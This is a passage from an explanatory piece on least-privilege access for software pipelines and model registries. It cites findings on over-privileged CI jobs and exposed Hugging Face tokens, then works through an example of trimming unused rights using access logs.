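In both of those jobs, the other steps could have uploaded images too, since they shared the token. Two jobs are far too few to estimate how common this is. None of the 83 types of unneeded permission that Moazen and colleagues found in the 42 over-privileged jobs concerned packages. In any case, the repository token doesn't control access to Docker Hub, PyPI or a company's storage on AWS, where many projects keep their releases.

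For model registries, the closest figure is the share with write access among the exposed Hugging Face tokens that Lanyado found, but it doesn't show how many needed that access.

Outsiders can't easily fill this gap because companies set these rights in private accounts. But a company can measure its own, and AWS and Google both offer tools that compare the permissions an identity holds with those it has used. Suppose a pipeline's identity can read, register, promote and delete any of 20 models, for a total of 80 rights. If logs from the past 90 days show that it only read and registered versions of one model, it used 2 of the 80.

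The other 78 are candidates for removal, but the pipeline may still need some of them. For example, it may have to promote an older version after a failed release, which might happen once a year. The pipeline also may not need every right it has used, since a test job may download a whole model when it could have sent the model questions instead. The logs can shorten the list of rights, but somebody who knows the pipeline has to decide which ones to keep.
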